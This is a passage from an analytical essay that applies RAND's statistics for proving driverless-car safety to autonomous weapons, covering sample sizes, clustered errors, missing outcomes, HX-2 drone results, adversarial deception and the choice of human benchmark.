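The argument's second premise is that evidence can show that machines make fewer errors than people. For road deaths, this takes an enormous amount of driving because human drivers kill so rarely. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill fewer people. The same calculation requires far fewer engagements for weapons, and an army in a large war could reach that number quickly. But the data would prove little unless the army knew whom the weapons had hit and the engagements came from many different battles fought with the same software.

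### RAND's calculation

The simplest case is a car that never kills anyone during the test. Let R be the probability that a car gets through any given mile without a death. The probability that it gets through n miles in a row is R multiplied by itself n times. If that probability is very small and the car manages it anyway, its true safety is probably better than R. For a chosen level of confidence C, the number of death-free miles required is

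n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At the human death rate, R is 0.9999999891. With 95% confidence, n comes to 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 miles per hour. For rare events there is a shortcut that gives nearly the same answer: divide three by the rate.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than putting a ceiling on it. Estimating the rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that cars 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive about 5 billion miles for an even chance of a statistically significant result. An 80% chance, the usual target (called 80% power), would take 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the cars were only 5% safer.

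Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20% reduction in injuries. Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June, which is enough to show that its cars injure fewer people, but not yet that they kill fewer. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so cars exactly as deadly would still have about a 5% chance of covering it without a death.

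Waymo's cars now drive millions of miles a week, so their total has almost certainly passed 275 million since June. But 275 million miles is enough only if no one has died, even in crashes that other drivers caused. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million. Waymo may still settle the question fairly soon. If its cars reduce deaths by 80%, roughly as they have reduced injuries, it would have a nearly 90% chance of showing that they are safer after 580 million miles. RAND's figure of 11 billion miles is for a car that is only slightly better than a human driver.

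These calculations treat the human death rate as known, but Kalra and Paddock warn that it is uncertain. One year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate, which also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars got better. A fairer test would also allow for uncertainty in the human rate, and would need even more miles.

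### The same calculation for weapons

An engagement is much more likely to go wrong than a mile of driving, so testing a weapon takes far fewer engagements than testing a car takes miles. No settled figure exists for how often soldiers attack the wrong person, so the rates here are illustrations. If soldiers err once in 50 engagements, then by the formula a weapon must complete 149 engagements without an error to show that it errs less often. If they err once in 1,000, it must complete 2,995.

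A test that allows no errors would fail many good weapons. Suppose that a weapon errs once in 100 engagements and soldiers err once in 50. The weapon would get through 149 engagements without an error only about 22% of the time. A single error would raise the number of engagements required from 149 to 236.

It is therefore better to count errors on both sides and compare the rates. If p is the soldiers' error rate and q is the weapon's, the number of engagements needed on each side is roughly

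n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 1.645 keeps the risk of approving a weapon that is no better than soldiers at or below 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of recognising one that is better. If p is 2% and q is 1%, the test needs about 1,800 engagements by soldiers and another 1,800 by the weapon.

| Soldiers' error rate | Error-free engagements needed to show that the weapon errs less | Engagements needed on each side if the weapon errs half as often |
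|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 710 |
| 1 in 50 | 149 | 1,800 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 37,000 |

As with cars, small improvements are the hardest to prove. Showing that a weapon reduces a 2% error rate by a fifth would take about 13,700 engagements by the weapon and as many by soldiers. Showing a reduction of nine tenths would take a few hundred of each.

Ukrainian companies made more than 1.5 million small piloted attack drones in 2024, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Even the largest number of engagements, the 37,000 in the last row, equals only about 2.5% of that output. If counting attacks were enough, an army that used autonomous weapons widely could finish the test within a year.

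Kalra and Paddock mention a less demanding test, which a machine passes if it is at most slightly worse than a person. That might satisfy a general who wants to keep soldiers out of danger. But it cannot support the argument against human control, because a weapon that errs as often as soldiers do saves no civilian lives.

### Errors that come in clusters

These formulas assume that engagements are independent, like coin tosses, but attacks by autonomous weapons are much less so. Hundreds of drones may run the same software, and on one day in one village they encounter the same light, clothes and farm tools. If the classifier mistakes a hoe for a rifle, every drone there will make the same mistake. Shared software may have led to repeated errors like this in 2003, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within two weeks. Soldiers' errors cluster too, since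 a whole unit can share a bad map, but two soldiers can look at the same farmer and disagree.

Statisticians correct for clustering by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. The correlation is zero when they are unrelated and one when they always turn out the same way. If each battle contains 50 engagements and the correlation is 0.1, the divisor is 5.9, so 1,800 engagements from 36 battles count as only about 305 independent ones.

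To make up the loss, the army would need about 10,600 engagements from 212 battles. More engagements per battle would hardly help, because with a correlation of 0.1, no battle can count for more than ten independent engagements, even if the drones attack a thousand times in it. The 0.1 is an assumption, and an army would need data on many battles to estimate the real figure.

Waymo's cars share their software too, but their miles come from several years of ordinary traffic, and a typical crash happens on its own.

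### Missing outcomes and changing software

A car crash usually leaves witnesses, a damaged vehicle and sensor recordings, but an attack drone destroys its own camera when it hits, often in enemy-held territory. InternetUA, summarising an article in New Scientist, reports a Ukrainian experiment near Bakhmut about two years earlier. The drones lost contact with their operators once they entered the area, then searched for targets and attacked on their own. Their developers say that destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers were found there afterwards. This is fair evidence that the drones could find and hit something, but poor evidence about their errors, because a search of the ground may miss a dead farmer and cannot easily establish whether a dead soldier had been trying to surrender.

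More data does not solve this problem. Suppose that soldiers and drones both err in 2% of engagements, and that the army learns of all the soldiers' errors but only half of the drones'. The drones will appear to err 1% of the time. After a few thousand engagements the difference will be statistically significant, even though the true error rates are equal. Waymo can correct for unreported human crashes because researchers have estimated how many there are. An army would need a similar estimate of its drones' undetected errors.

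Software also changes while the data build up. Waymo combines the crashes from all its releases because each release alone has too few to analyse. It uses pre-release tests rather than its crash record to decide whether a new release is safe. This is reasonable for a company whose results have stayed steady for years.

Military software can change within days. CSIS describes Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises approaching drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to retrain the system, and then updates every station remotely. If developers retrained a hunting drone that often, each version might carry out 1,800 attacks, but it could not take part in 212 separate battles before it was replaced. Developers make such updates partly because the enemy keeps changing what the drones encounter.

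An army could combine results from several software versions, as Waymo does, but the average error rate would then mostly describe versions it no longer used. If 1,800 engagements were spread evenly over six versions, the newest would account for 300. Even if all 300 were free of error, they would show only that the newest version errs less than about once in 100 engagements, and clustering would weaken that result further.

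### Errors per what?

Road safety researchers mostly agree to count harm per mile. There is no equivalent agreement for weapons, and the choice of measure can change whether the weapon or the soldier appears to err less. Suppose a group of drones and a group of soldiers each observe 10,000 people. The drones attack 100 people, two of them wrongly, and the soldiers attack 20, one wrongly. The drones err in 2% of their attacks and the soldiers in 5%, but the drones wrongly attack twice as many people for the same number observed.

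The number of errors per engagement measures how often a decision to attack is wrong. Errors per person observed, or per hour of searching, are a better measure of the danger to a village under a drone's flight path.

A rate based on victims can also fall without the machines becoming any safer. Waymo says it avoids using injured people per mile because that rate would fall as its fleet grew, even if each car crashed just as often. More crashes would involve two Waymos, so the same number of injured people would be divided by more miles. Civilian deaths per drone would have a similar problem. If five drones were sent instead of one to destroy the same house, killing the two civilians inside, the rate would be 0.4 deaths per drone instead of two.

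### Hit rates from Ukraine and from test ranges

Manufacturers and armies have published many figures on how often AI-guided drones hit their targets. A hit rate measures how often a weapon strikes its target, including targets that should not have been attacked, so these figures don't show how often the drones make wrongful engagements.

Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, gives the most widely quoted figure. Autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%, according to the passage that Breaking Defense (2025) quotes. The gain comes mainly from steering, because a drone that guides itself can still reach its target when jamming cuts off its pilot. The maker of the Bumblebee claims a similar direct-hit rate of over 70%, but DroneXL (2026) traces that number to a sales pamphlet. The pamphlet also mentions more than 1,000 combat flights by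 the spring of 2025. Those flights would be a useful sample if someone had recorded what each drone hit, but they would mostly test human judgment, because a pilot selects the Bumblebee's target.

Better steering can increase the harm from choosing the wrong targets. Suppose an army launches 100 drones at civilians whom someone has mistaken for soldiers. If 15% of the drones hit what they aim at, 15 will strike a civilian, and if 75% do, 75 will. The more accurate drones produce five times as many wrongful hits with the same errors of identification. They may still reduce a different kind of harm, since a drone that misses a truck can land on a house.

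The HX-2, an attack drone made by the German company Helsing, has the most detailed published record. Its software can find a target by itself, and once the pilot confirms the choice the drone completes the attack alone, according to DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026). Results have varied enormously:

- In Ukraine, it achieved its intended effect in 5 of 14 deployments, or 36%, according to a confidential briefing described in Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine*.
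- In a US Army exercise in Lithuania in 2026, it scored 15 hits and two near misses in 17 flights while under jamming, as reported in Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing’s HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania*.
- In German tests in 2025, it destroyed its targets more than 90% of the time, according to the head of the German armed forces, whom Kohanets and Frolova, in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*, cite.

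With so few flights, each percentage is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 13 to 65% for the Ukrainian result and 64 to 99% for the exercise. The two results still differ by too much for chance to be a plausible explanation, but the drones probably differed too. Defence officials and Helsing replied that the Ukrainian figures came from an earlier configuration. *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the model lacked some of the AI components meant for autonomous control. If so, the front-line result partly reflects the missing software.

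The figures also have different denominators. In one set of front-line tests, only 25% of the HX-2s launched, and three sources blamed the catapult, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*. A drone that fails to launch lowers the success rate per deployment but doesn't affect the rate per flight. The German army seems to expect a much lower hit rate in combat than on the test range. It apparently counts on an effective hit rate of at least 25% in combat for this class of drone, according to hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026).

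Helsing told DW that the HX-2 had not yet flown often enough at the front for a fundamental assessment of its performance in war. That is a fair reply to critics who rely on 14 deployments, but it applies equally to anyone who relies on the 17 flights in Lithuania that appeared successful. Even if none of those 17 drones targeted a wrong object, the true error rate could still be as high as about 16%.

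A Ukrainian commander told DW that the HX-2 drone can identify targets but cannot tell whether one has already been destroyed. When the target is a tank, this wastes a drone. A drone used against people that had a similar weakness could kill soldiers who are too badly wounded to fight and are therefore no longer lawful targets.

### Substitutes for combat data

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other methods, including simulation, tests of particular scenarios and small pilot studies. Armies can use similar methods, some of which address problems that combat data cannot.

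Testers on a range know what every object is, which solves the problem of missing outcomes, but only if the range includes things the weapon should leave alone. In November 2026, German troops in Lithuania flew the HX-2 and its competitor, the Virtus, against tank targets with inert warheads, InternetUA reports. Such a trial can measure hits, but if the range has only tanks on it, the trial can't measure how often a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank. Germany's parliament allows the army to buy these drones in quantity only after they pass qualification, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). A similar condition could require tests with tractors, buses and people carrying tools.

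Even then, the share of wrongful attacks would depend on the mix of fighters and civilians. Take a classifier that recognises 90% of fighters and wrongly labels 1% of civilians as fighters. On a range with 100 actors playing fighters and 100 playing civilians, it would pick out 90 fighters and one civilian, so about 1% of its attacks would be wrongful. In a town with 100 fighters and 9,900 civilians, with the same error rates, it would pick out 90 fighters and 99 civilians, and more than half of its attacks would be wrongful. A test report that gives only its accuracy on the range would badly mislead a commander in the town.

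Simulation can supply the right mix, along with rare situations that nobody could stage safely. A developer can run a million simulated attacks overnight and repeat them for every software update. But all those runs share the simulator's assumptions. If its simulated civilians never run towards a drone or carry anything that looks like a weapon, more runs will not expose the error. Simulation is therefore much better at finding faults than at proving that a weapon has few of them.

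Another method is to run the software silently while people make the decisions. The classifier watches the same video as a human operator and records whom it would have attacked, but has no control over the weapon. Early tests of driverless cars worked in a related way. A trained driver took over when the car seemed about to fail, and engineers later worked out whether it would have crashed otherwise. For weapons, this method allows testing in real places with a realistic mix of people, without trusting the machine with anyone's life. It also needs fewer scenes, because the operator and the classifier judge the same ones. In the earlier example of error rates of 2% and 1%, about 1,800 scenes in total would be enough if the errors were unrelated, instead of 1,800 for each.

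The weakness is how the testers decide who was right. If they treat the operator's choice as correct, the classifier can at best match the operator. They need independent evidence about each person in the video, especially in the scenes where the operator and the classifier disagreed. Later footage or intelligence will sometimes provide it, but often nobody will ever learn whether a person was a civilian.

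Developers can also replay old cases. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers around Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of each driver in turn. In simulation, the software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. An army could do the same with past strikes that killed civilians by mistake. The result would show how many known human errors a machine might have avoided, but it would not measure the new errors that the machine would make in cases that people handled correctly.

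To find those, the developers would have to replay ordinary missions as well. Plenty of footage exists. InternetUA reports that the American company Enabled Intelligence has added more than 500,000 hours of combat drone footage from Ukraine to its library for training military AI. But footage that a model has trained on is useless for testing it. According to CSIS, the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI team keeps a separate set for testing, with tanks in different colours, under camouflage, hidden in bushes or covered with anti-drone nets. A similar set for a drone that attacks people would need thousands of scenes of civilians who look like fighters, each with a reliable record of who they really were.

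Pilot studies come closest to real use. Kalra and Paddock recommended them for cars, together with rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. An army could likewise begin with autonomous attacks on warships or radars far from any town, and have people investigate each one. This would test the guidance, the reliability of the software and the army's ability to keep honest records. It would provide almost no evidence about how well the weapon distinguishes civilians from fighters, because hardly any civilians would be nearby.

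## Does a safety record hold against an enemy trying to defeat the machine?

A past error rate predicts a future one only if conditions stay roughly the same. Waymo's record is a fairly good guide to its future safety, because next month's traffic in Phoenix will look much like last month's. Past performance is less reliable for a weapon, because the enemy has a strong reason to change the conditions once the weapon starts to work.

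An overall error rate is an average over many kinds of scene. Suppose a hunting drone's classifier picks a wrong target in 0.5% of ordinary scenes but in 40% of one rare kind, such as people carrying long objects at dusk. If the rare kind makes up 1% of the test scenes, the overall rate is about 0.9%. If enemy fighters then start moving at dusk among farmers with tools, so that the rare kind makes up half of all scenes, the same software will have an error rate of about 20%.

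On a road, most conditions make such a shift less likely. Governments build and mark roads to common standards, and the police punish drivers who ignore the rules. Nearly all road users, even careless ones, want to avoid a crash, and they often brake or swerve to make up for someone else's mistake. Paul Scharre described the contrast with weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, his 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Everyone who runs a nuclear power plant or a spacecraft wants it to work safely, whereas armies build weapons for use against enemies who want those weapons to fail.

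### Mapped cities and battlefields

Waymo chooses its own operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light in which its cars may drive themselves. It maps a city before it carries passengers there, and it can suspend service when conditions fall outside the domain.

An army can define a similar domain for a weapon, but it cannot keep battlefield conditions within that domain. Shelling can fill a street the army mapped last week with rubble and smoke, and residents may flee or come back. The enemy can also move the fighting to wherever the weapon performs worst.

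This would matter less if the weapon could detect that it had left its domain and hold its fire. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires something close to this. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must break off or request operator input. Software can easily check the time and the weapon's position, but detecting that the people below dress differently from the people in its training images is much harder.

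ARI, a US group that campaigns for AI regulation, gives the example of Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in drone and satellite images. Its developers had trained it on images from the war in Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine and the US tried to use Maven to track refugee movements, it was of little use until the developers added satellite images of Ukraine. Maven failed even though nobody had tried to deceive it, and the failure was fairly harmless because Maven only passes its results to people.

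### How an enemy can make the machine fail

Deception does not always endanger civilians. Camouflage hides a real target, so the weapon misses it and the army that launched the weapon is worse off. A decoy, such as a dummy tank, wastes a weapon but puts civilians at risk only if they are nearby.

Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator or disrupts the satellite signals it navigates by. A driverless car in trouble can usually stop at the side of the road, but a drone over enemy territory has to crash, turn back or carry on alone. Armies increasingly want it to carry on. The Belfer Center at Harvard expects that better defences against drones will make semi-autonomous weapons less effective and fully autonomous ones more urgent. An enemy can therefore reduce human control over a weapon just when the scene below is most confusing.

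Misleading inputs exploit the difference between what a person sees and what a classifier calculates. ARI cites an experiment in which an image-recognition system confidently classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign after researchers stuck tape on it. CNAS describes a 2015 study of neural networks that generally recognised objects about as well as people do. The networks labelled images of static and wavy lines as animals with more than 99.6% confidence. Newer classifiers may resist these tricks, but an enemy can look for others. An enemy might also corrupt the system's training data, or simply learn how the weapon behaves and take advantage of it.

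A predictable weapon is easier for its commander to control, but it is also easier for the enemy to fool. This dilemma hardly exists on roads, where everyone is safer when a driverless car behaves predictably.

Fighters who dress as civilians cause the most serious problem. The laws of war forbid fighters to pose as civilians in order to attack, but some do it anyway. In the earlier example of a town with 100 fighters and 9,900 civilians, the classifier picked out 90 fighters and 99 civilians. If the fighters take off their uniforms, the classifier will miss most of them. The army can make it more sensitive until it recognises 90 of them again, but it might then mislabel 10% of civilians instead of 1%, picking out 990 civilians along with the 90 fighters. The extra danger comes as much from the army's reaction as from the disguise, and soldiers who start to suspect everyone create the same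 danger.

### One flaw in every copy

CNAS considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would all make exactly the same mistake, but thousands of drones with the same software might. This makes a weapon harder to test, and it also means that many drones could cause harm at once.

Suppose each battle involves 1,000 engagements. Soldiers err in 2% of them, or about 20 per battle. Drones make no errors in 99 battles out of 100, but in the remaining one some condition triggers a flaw and all 1,000 attacks are errors. The drones average ten errors per battle, half as many as the soldiers, but the army would have about a 37% chance of fighting 99 battles without seeing the flaw. An enemy who discovered the trigger could set it off in every battle until someone grounded the drones.

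How far the harm spreads also depends on the weapon. CNAS compares several weapons that attack radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, but it can attack only once because it destroys itself in the attack. A drone that carried several missiles could repeat the same mistake until it ran out. If all three used the same faulty software, the drone could do the most damage.

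A rare fault can still produce a high error rate. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries fired in only 11 engagements, and in two of them (18%) they shot down friendly aircraft. But with 60 batteries in the field and 41,000 coalition sorties, the batteries had perhaps millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. The day after the first shoot-down, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it. Human crews were able to halt the system after each incident. CNAS thinks that a Patriot nobody could halt might have shot down many more aircraft.

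### Cummings on the lessons from cars

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former US Navy fighter pilot, uses driverless cars as a warning about weapons in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026). She turned to cars because armies rarely reveal how their AI fails, while driverless car operators must report crashes to the US government. She expects weapons to have four of the same problems: hallucinations, poor handling of uncertainty, planning failures, and latent failures that appear only in real use. Her main evidence is a breakdown of driverless car crashes in California in 2023.

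| Cause of the crash | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | A car brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist, and the driver behind runs into it |
| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% | A Cruise taxi hits and drags a pedestrian whom another car has knocked into its path |
| Missed detection | 10% | A Waymo drives into a pole or a gate |
| Planning mistake | 7% | A car misjudges how a bicycle moves, and the cyclist runs into it |

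Cummings uses "hallucinations" to mean false detections. Nobody knows for certain what causes them, though shadows and low sun may contribute, and she says there is no known solution. The kind of error that makes a car brake for an obstacle that isn't there would make a weapon attack a false target.

The Cruise crash is her main example of poor handling of uncertainty. The car's software predicted a collision at least seven seconds before the impact, but the car sped up instead of slowing down or sounding its horn. It braked once it detected the pedestrian in front of it. After the pedestrian fell under the car, where it had no sensors, the software lost track of her, and the car dragged her about six metres towards the kerb. A human driver would probably have realised that someone who had just disappeared in front of the car was under it.

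Cummings cites Waymo's recall of its whole fleet as an example of bad planning. The cars had kept driving around stopped school buses, which is illegal in the United States, though nobody was hurt.

Cummings's point about latent failures matters most for weapons. According to her, designers had anticipated only the two smaller groups in the table. The other two, which account for 83% of the crashes, appeared only when the cars drove on public roads.

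These figures are good evidence of how driverless cars fail, but not of how often they do. If a car avoids most other kinds of crash, rear-end crashes will make up a large share of its total even if it has few of them, as Waymo's record shows. A rear-end crash also doesn't necessarily mean that the car in front braked for no reason. And Cruise, whose record was worse than Waymo's, was still operating for most of 2023.

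Waymo's cars do have a low crash rate, although they achieve it with help from remote staff. Cummings goes too far when she says that, because remote staff help all driverless cars, any claim that AI drives better than people is false.

She is most worried about generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. She ranks AI systems by how badly a failure could hurt people and by how much their output can vary for the same input. Weapons run by generative AI rank worst on both measures, with driverless cars just behind. Some of her evidence is out of date. She cites tests of GPT-4 and other old models, including one test in which the best score for spatial reasoning was 53%. She also says that such models cannot reliably do mathematics, although their successors now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Her concern about varying output doesn't depend on those tests, since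 a very capable model can still respond differently to the same scene.

Cummings nevertheless opposes a ban. She considers one impractical because the AI in a weapon may be the same as the AI in a smart home device or in software that plans routes for airliners. She also notes that important countries never joined the treaty against landmines. Because weapons move too fast for people to supervise, she wants people to certify them beforehand, an idea she proposed in 2019 in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. This would require physical test ranges, since simulation alone may never reveal latent failures. Countries would also need to develop common test procedures together. She also wants companies and governments to share what goes wrong, as airlines did when they introduced more automation in the 1990s.

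The shared technology is a weak argument against a ban. Chlorine purifies drinking water, but a treaty still forbids its use as a weapon. Inspectors would find a software ban harder to enforce, though, because an update could turn a drone that waits for approval into one that doesn't. Her evidence also makes certification look less reliable. If designers failed to foresee the causes of 83% of crashes on ordinary roads, testers will miss some of a weapon's failures too, and the enemy will search for those failures.

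US policy, in Directive 3000.09, already requires testing to give enough confidence that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Scharre (2023) pointed out that the previous version required testers to "ensure" this, a stricter standard that probably no test could meet. Senior officials must also review a modified weapon again if the countermeasures they expect differ substantially from those they considered before. This rule is sensible, but it only works if officials can review weapons as fast as the enemy changes tactics.

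### Ramos on sea, sky and streets

Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, thinks the answer depends on where the weapon fights. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse with a target. Ramos rejects them for close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window may be hanging up laundry or preparing to shoot. Soldiers judge such scenes from context and behaviour, and Ramos doesn't believe that more data or computing power would let a machine do the same.

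Ramos's main example is his own mistake. In August 2009 his platoon had been fighting in the mountains for 20 hours. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but the location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks an AI system that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he would still want a person to decide.

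The story is better evidence that ground combat is confusing than that people judge it well. Ramos had skilled soldiers and several sources of information, and he still misjudged the situation. A machine with the same reports might well have fired too. He predicts that machines will never learn to read a street, which is risky given how quickly AI is improving, but his distinction between environments doesn't depend on that prediction. However good the software becomes, a crowded street gives an enemy far more ways to hide and to imitate civilians than the open ocean does.

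### Deceived soldiers, sabotaged taxis and faster updates

Enemies deceive people as well as machines. The Allies fooled German observers with inflatable tanks in 1944. Heller (2023) complains that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Deception therefore weakens the case for machines only if it affects them more than it affects soldiers.

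A human operator may catch a machine's error by doubting information that makes no sense. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real first strike would involve more than five, so he reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. But the crew of the Vincennes did not see through false information, and one good decision doesn't establish how often people do.

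People sometimes attack self-driving cars too. In 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, and in 2024 a crowd there set fire to a Waymo. But such attacks are rare, the police can investigate them, and they usually leave a car standing still. In 2015 two hackers showed that they could take remote control of a car's steering and brakes, but no government is known to spend defence money on making driverless taxis hit people. If one did, Waymo's record would be a much poorer guide to its future safety.

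The best argument for machines is that developers can correct an error in every copy at once. Waymo did this with the school buses, whereas retraining thousands of soldiers takes months. Whether this advantage is enough depends on how quickly developers can make the correction. Suppose the drone's error rate is 0.9% normally and 20% while a new enemy trick works, and that the enemy finds a new trick every four weeks. If developers need a week to fix each one, the average error rate is about 5.7%. If they need only a day, it is about 1.6%. Compared with soldiers who err 2% of the time throughout, the drone would be much worse with week-long fixes and slightly better with one-day fixes. But developers can start only after someone has noticed the problem, which takes longer because the drones destroy their own cameras.

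### Targets that are hard to confuse with civilians

Some weapons can avoid most of these problems because of what they attack. A Phalanx recognises an incoming missile largely by its speed and course towards the ship, and the enemy cannot change either much without spoiling the attack. An enemy may still get past the Phalanx, for example by firing too many missiles at once, but this mostly endangers the ship.

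Rule-makers already treat such weapons differently. The Department of Defense doesn't require its senior review for supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if the weapons target objects and not people. ARI wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before any autonomous lethal attack, but would exempt defensive systems that can't wait that long.

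Some air defence is more complicated. The Patriot operates over longer distances, in skies shared with friendly aircraft, and in 2003 it mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile. Weapons that seek out warships or radars are also harder cases than the Phalanx, because merchant ships use the same seas as warships and a radar may stand next to homes. An army can reduce the danger by limiting the weapon to an area and a time in which it has good reason to expect no civilians. This is the closest wartime equivalent to Waymo limiting its cars to mapped streets.

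The comparison with self-driving cars is strongest for short-range defences against missiles and rockets where no civilian or friendly aircraft are flying. It is weaker but still reasonable for weapons that attack warships far from shipping lanes. It is weakest for a drone that targets people in a town, where enemy fighters can look like civilians by changing clothes.

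## Which human, and which alternative, should the machine be compared with?

Suppose a hunting drone attacks the wrong person in 2% of its engagements. It may be safer than a tired soldier on patrol but more dangerous than a pilot with an hour to watch the same street. The claim that a weapon is "safer than a human" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies which human, doing which job, with how much time and information. Whether a human-control mandate leads to more deaths also depends on what the army would do without the drone, and having a soldier decide alone is only one possibility.

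### Which driver?

Waymo's human benchmark is an average that includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. It works well for predicting how many injuries a city will have if driverless taxis replace a typical mix of human trips, but poorly for helping a sober, careful person decide whether to drive home or take a taxi.

The choice of human driver can change whether a driverless car counts as safer. Suppose that drunk and distracted drivers cover 5% of all miles but have 40% of the crashes. Everyone else then has 60% of the crashes over 95% of the miles, a rate 37% below the average. A driverless car that crashes 20% less than the average driver would crash about 27% more than these sober, attentive drivers. A car that crashes 82% less than average, Waymo's figure for injury crashes, would still crash about 70% less than they do.

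Waymo's researchers have also built a computer model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the road, called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict). Nobody drives like this all the time, so the model is a more demanding benchmark than real drivers. In 2022 the researchers simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, replacing the driver who had to react to someone else's mistake with either the model or Waymo's software. The model avoided 62.5% of the crashes and the software avoided 75%, so the software crashed a third less often. That margin is much narrower than Waymo's lead over average drivers, and it comes from a small set of crashes and a model that Waymo designed.

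The comparison also depends on the human's car. IIHS has found that automatic braking roughly halves the rate at which cars run into the vehicle in front, so a person in a new car is a harder standard to meet than a person in an old one. Swiss Re's comparison with recent models suggests that Waymo's cars are safer than those drivers too, though it did not isolate automatic braking. The human crash rate also varies by city. On the streets where Waymo's taxis drive, human drivers have 0.10 crashes with serious injuries per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. A driverless car with a rate of 0.2 would be twice as dangerous as the human drivers in Phoenix and about half as dangerous as those in San Francisco.

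Waymo does better than every one of these benchmarks, so the choice of benchmark affects only the size of its lead. Nobody has comparable figures for an autonomous weapon, and one with a smaller lead could pass or fail depending on which soldiers it is compared with.

### Which soldier?

People who defend autonomous weapons often have a frightened soldier in mind. Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military, describe how such soldiers behaved at checkpoints and in convoys in Iraq in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022). Troops fired at vehicles and people that seemed threatening, and in the first half of 2005 they caused more than 500 civilian casualties this way. They tended to fire from much farther away than self-defence required. Drivers often failed to notice a soldier waving at them through the dust. Some soldiers used a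 green laser as a warning, but drivers thought green meant go.

A machine that did not fear for its own survival might do much better than soldiers at checkpoints. But civilian casualties at checkpoints fell sharply without autonomous weapons after US commanders changed the procedures in mid-2005, so a machine that outperformed soldiers that spring might not have outperformed the same soldiers in the autumn. Changing procedures can also increase civilian harm. Forces in Afghanistan gave up warning shots because a few had hurt civilians, but civilian harm rose, since soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn drivers.

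An aircrew with time to look again is a more demanding benchmark. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and thought they might be planting a bomb. The crew did not have to attack at once, so they moved to another angle and saw that the two were children.

However, having time does not guarantee a good decision. In Kabul in August 2021, a US drone strike killed ten civilians. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) reports that the military had mistaken an aid worker for an Islamic State fighter and did not see the children outside the frame of the drone's video. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025) cites the US Air Force Inspector General's conclusion that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the mistake.

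The most careful human benchmark is a targeting cell, a team that plans attacks in advance with the help of lawyers. For *The Uncounted*, the journalists Khan and Gopal (2017) visited the base in Qatar from which the United States and its allies directed their air war against the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq. Analysts there studied drone footage of daily life around a proposed target. Other specialists used three-dimensional computer models to choose the angle of attack, lawyers reviewed the plan, and a commander weighed the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. If the target stood beside an office building, the team might postpone the attack until night.

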